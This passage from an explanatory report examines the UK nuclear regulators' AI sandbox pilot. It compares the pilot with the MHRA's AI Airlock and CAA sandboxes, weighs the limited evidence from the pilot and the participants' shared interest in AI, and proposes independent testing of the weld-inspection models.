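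Another Airlock case may be more relevant to nuclear plants. The company Newton's Tree worked on monitoring AI devices continuously after hospitals install them. The MHRA says such monitoring could detect when clinicians become too reliant on a system because of fatigue or time pressure. A nuclear licensee could similarly record how often radiographers disagree with the weld models. If disagreement fell sharply while the rate of planted errors stayed the same, the radiographers would probably be checking less carefully.

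The Airlock separates structured discussions of realistic cases from work in a virtual test environment, according to the NHS. The nuclear sandboxes resembled the structured discussions. In its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, the MHRA concluded that controlled testing alone does not represent real-world performance well enough, and said it wants monitoring in service to complement it. The participating companies carried out all the testing and analysis themselves, according to the MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026). The MHRA helped choose the questions and advised on methods, but a sceptical reader would want someone else to repeat the most important results.

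When ONR and the Environment Agency planned their pilot, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had been running sandboxes for three years and advised them to expect many applications to fail. Participants in the CAA's sandboxes still learned quickly about an idea's problems and benefits. A high failure rate is reassuring in one respect, because it shows that taking part does not guarantee a favourable result.

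Companies have tested other uses of AI in workplace safety sandboxes. Balmforth (2025) describes challenges in which they tested AI for drafting risk assessments and an app for detecting tired workers. Both products could affect the safety of a hazardous plant, although neither would control it. A supervisor who relies on the app to decide who is fit for work needs to know how often it misses an exhausted worker.

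### How much AI nuclear plants actually use

ONR wrote in its June funding bid, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), that there were only limited examples of AI in active use at nuclear installations, particularly to support safety-related functions. It repeated this almost word for word in April 2026.

Other accounts from 2026 also describe early trials:

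- The American research organisation EPRI was developing an AI assistant to help the nuclear industry find information and make decisions. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, labelled every screenshot as unverified output.
- Another EPRI tool answered 80% of questions correctly or partially correctly in initial tests on a set that experts had prepared, EPRI (2026) reported. The figure would be more informative if it separated the two, because a partially correct answer about a safety procedure could be dangerous.
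- Energiforsk's *Uses for big data in the Nordic nuclear power plants* (2026) recommends that Nordic plants begin with well-defined pilot projects, with predictive maintenance as the first priority.
- The US Department of Energy completed a demonstration in which an AI tool drafted a chapter of a reactor licence application, according to Nuclear News.

None of these accounts describes a plant in which a trained model performs a safety function. They may miss some uses of AI, because companies don't publish everything they use and staff across an organisation can adopt an advisory tool without a formal project. But nuclear regulators have very little operating experience to check their advice against. They can't yet say, for example, how often operators notice a model's mistakes after two years of daily use.

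### What a sandbox can show

A workshop can reveal a gap in a proposal before anyone spends much money on it. Participants who work through the sorting example can ask what happens to an item the model misses, even before the model is finished. They can also find out whether the necessary evidence, such as enough films of defective welds, is likely to exist.

Workshops are much less informative about performance. ONR reports finding no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with the regulatory framework, but few proposals would be, since UK law mostly sets goals and doesn't prohibit particular technologies. The finding doesn't show whether the weld models can reach 90%, or whether the sludge model can work at all on real sludge. ONR says the outcome will depend on the detailed design and how the licensees carry it out.

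The participants also shared an interest in adopting AI. The licensees hoped to save large sums and paid their own costs. ONR had sought government money for a project to accelerate the use of AI, and promised in its bid to change industry attitudes, particularly aversion to risk. At the launch, ONR said that the industry leads for each case would drive the selection of participants. The final report's acknowledgements list regulators, licensees, a testing company and a university centre, but no organisation representing the radiographers or waste operators who would work with the models.

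This need not compromise the regulators' independence, because a separate team will judge real applications. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes ONR's then head of innovation as saying that the pilot encouraged new ideas without compromising that independence. Early contact can also improve safety if it leads a licensee to drop a poor design. But people who have spent months helping to improve a proposal may find its remaining weaknesses harder to see.

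The shared interest makes some findings more credible than others. The participants had little to gain by admitting that they could not put a reliability figure on AI, that the sector lacks skills, or that the sorting model finds only 80% of its targets. Their favourable reviews of the sandbox deserve less weight because ONR relied largely on participants' feedback.

ONR also proposed in its funding bid to explore a scale of "regulatory readiness" that would show licensees how close an AI system was to being acceptable. Possible criteria included understanding the system's failure modes, having independent protection and clearly dividing responsibilities between people and AI. The final report contains no such scale, though ONR plans to explore wider frameworks by the end of 2026. A scale could help licensees plan, but the independent team might feel pressure to accept a system that already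 had a high rating.

ONR and its partners intend to review progress in early 2027. They could learn much more from that review if the licensees ran the weld models on films chosen by someone outside the development team, including films of sound welds. Before seeing the results, radiographers could also predict which films the models would get wrong. This would test both the models and the licensees' understanding of them, without putting an unchecked weld into a plant.
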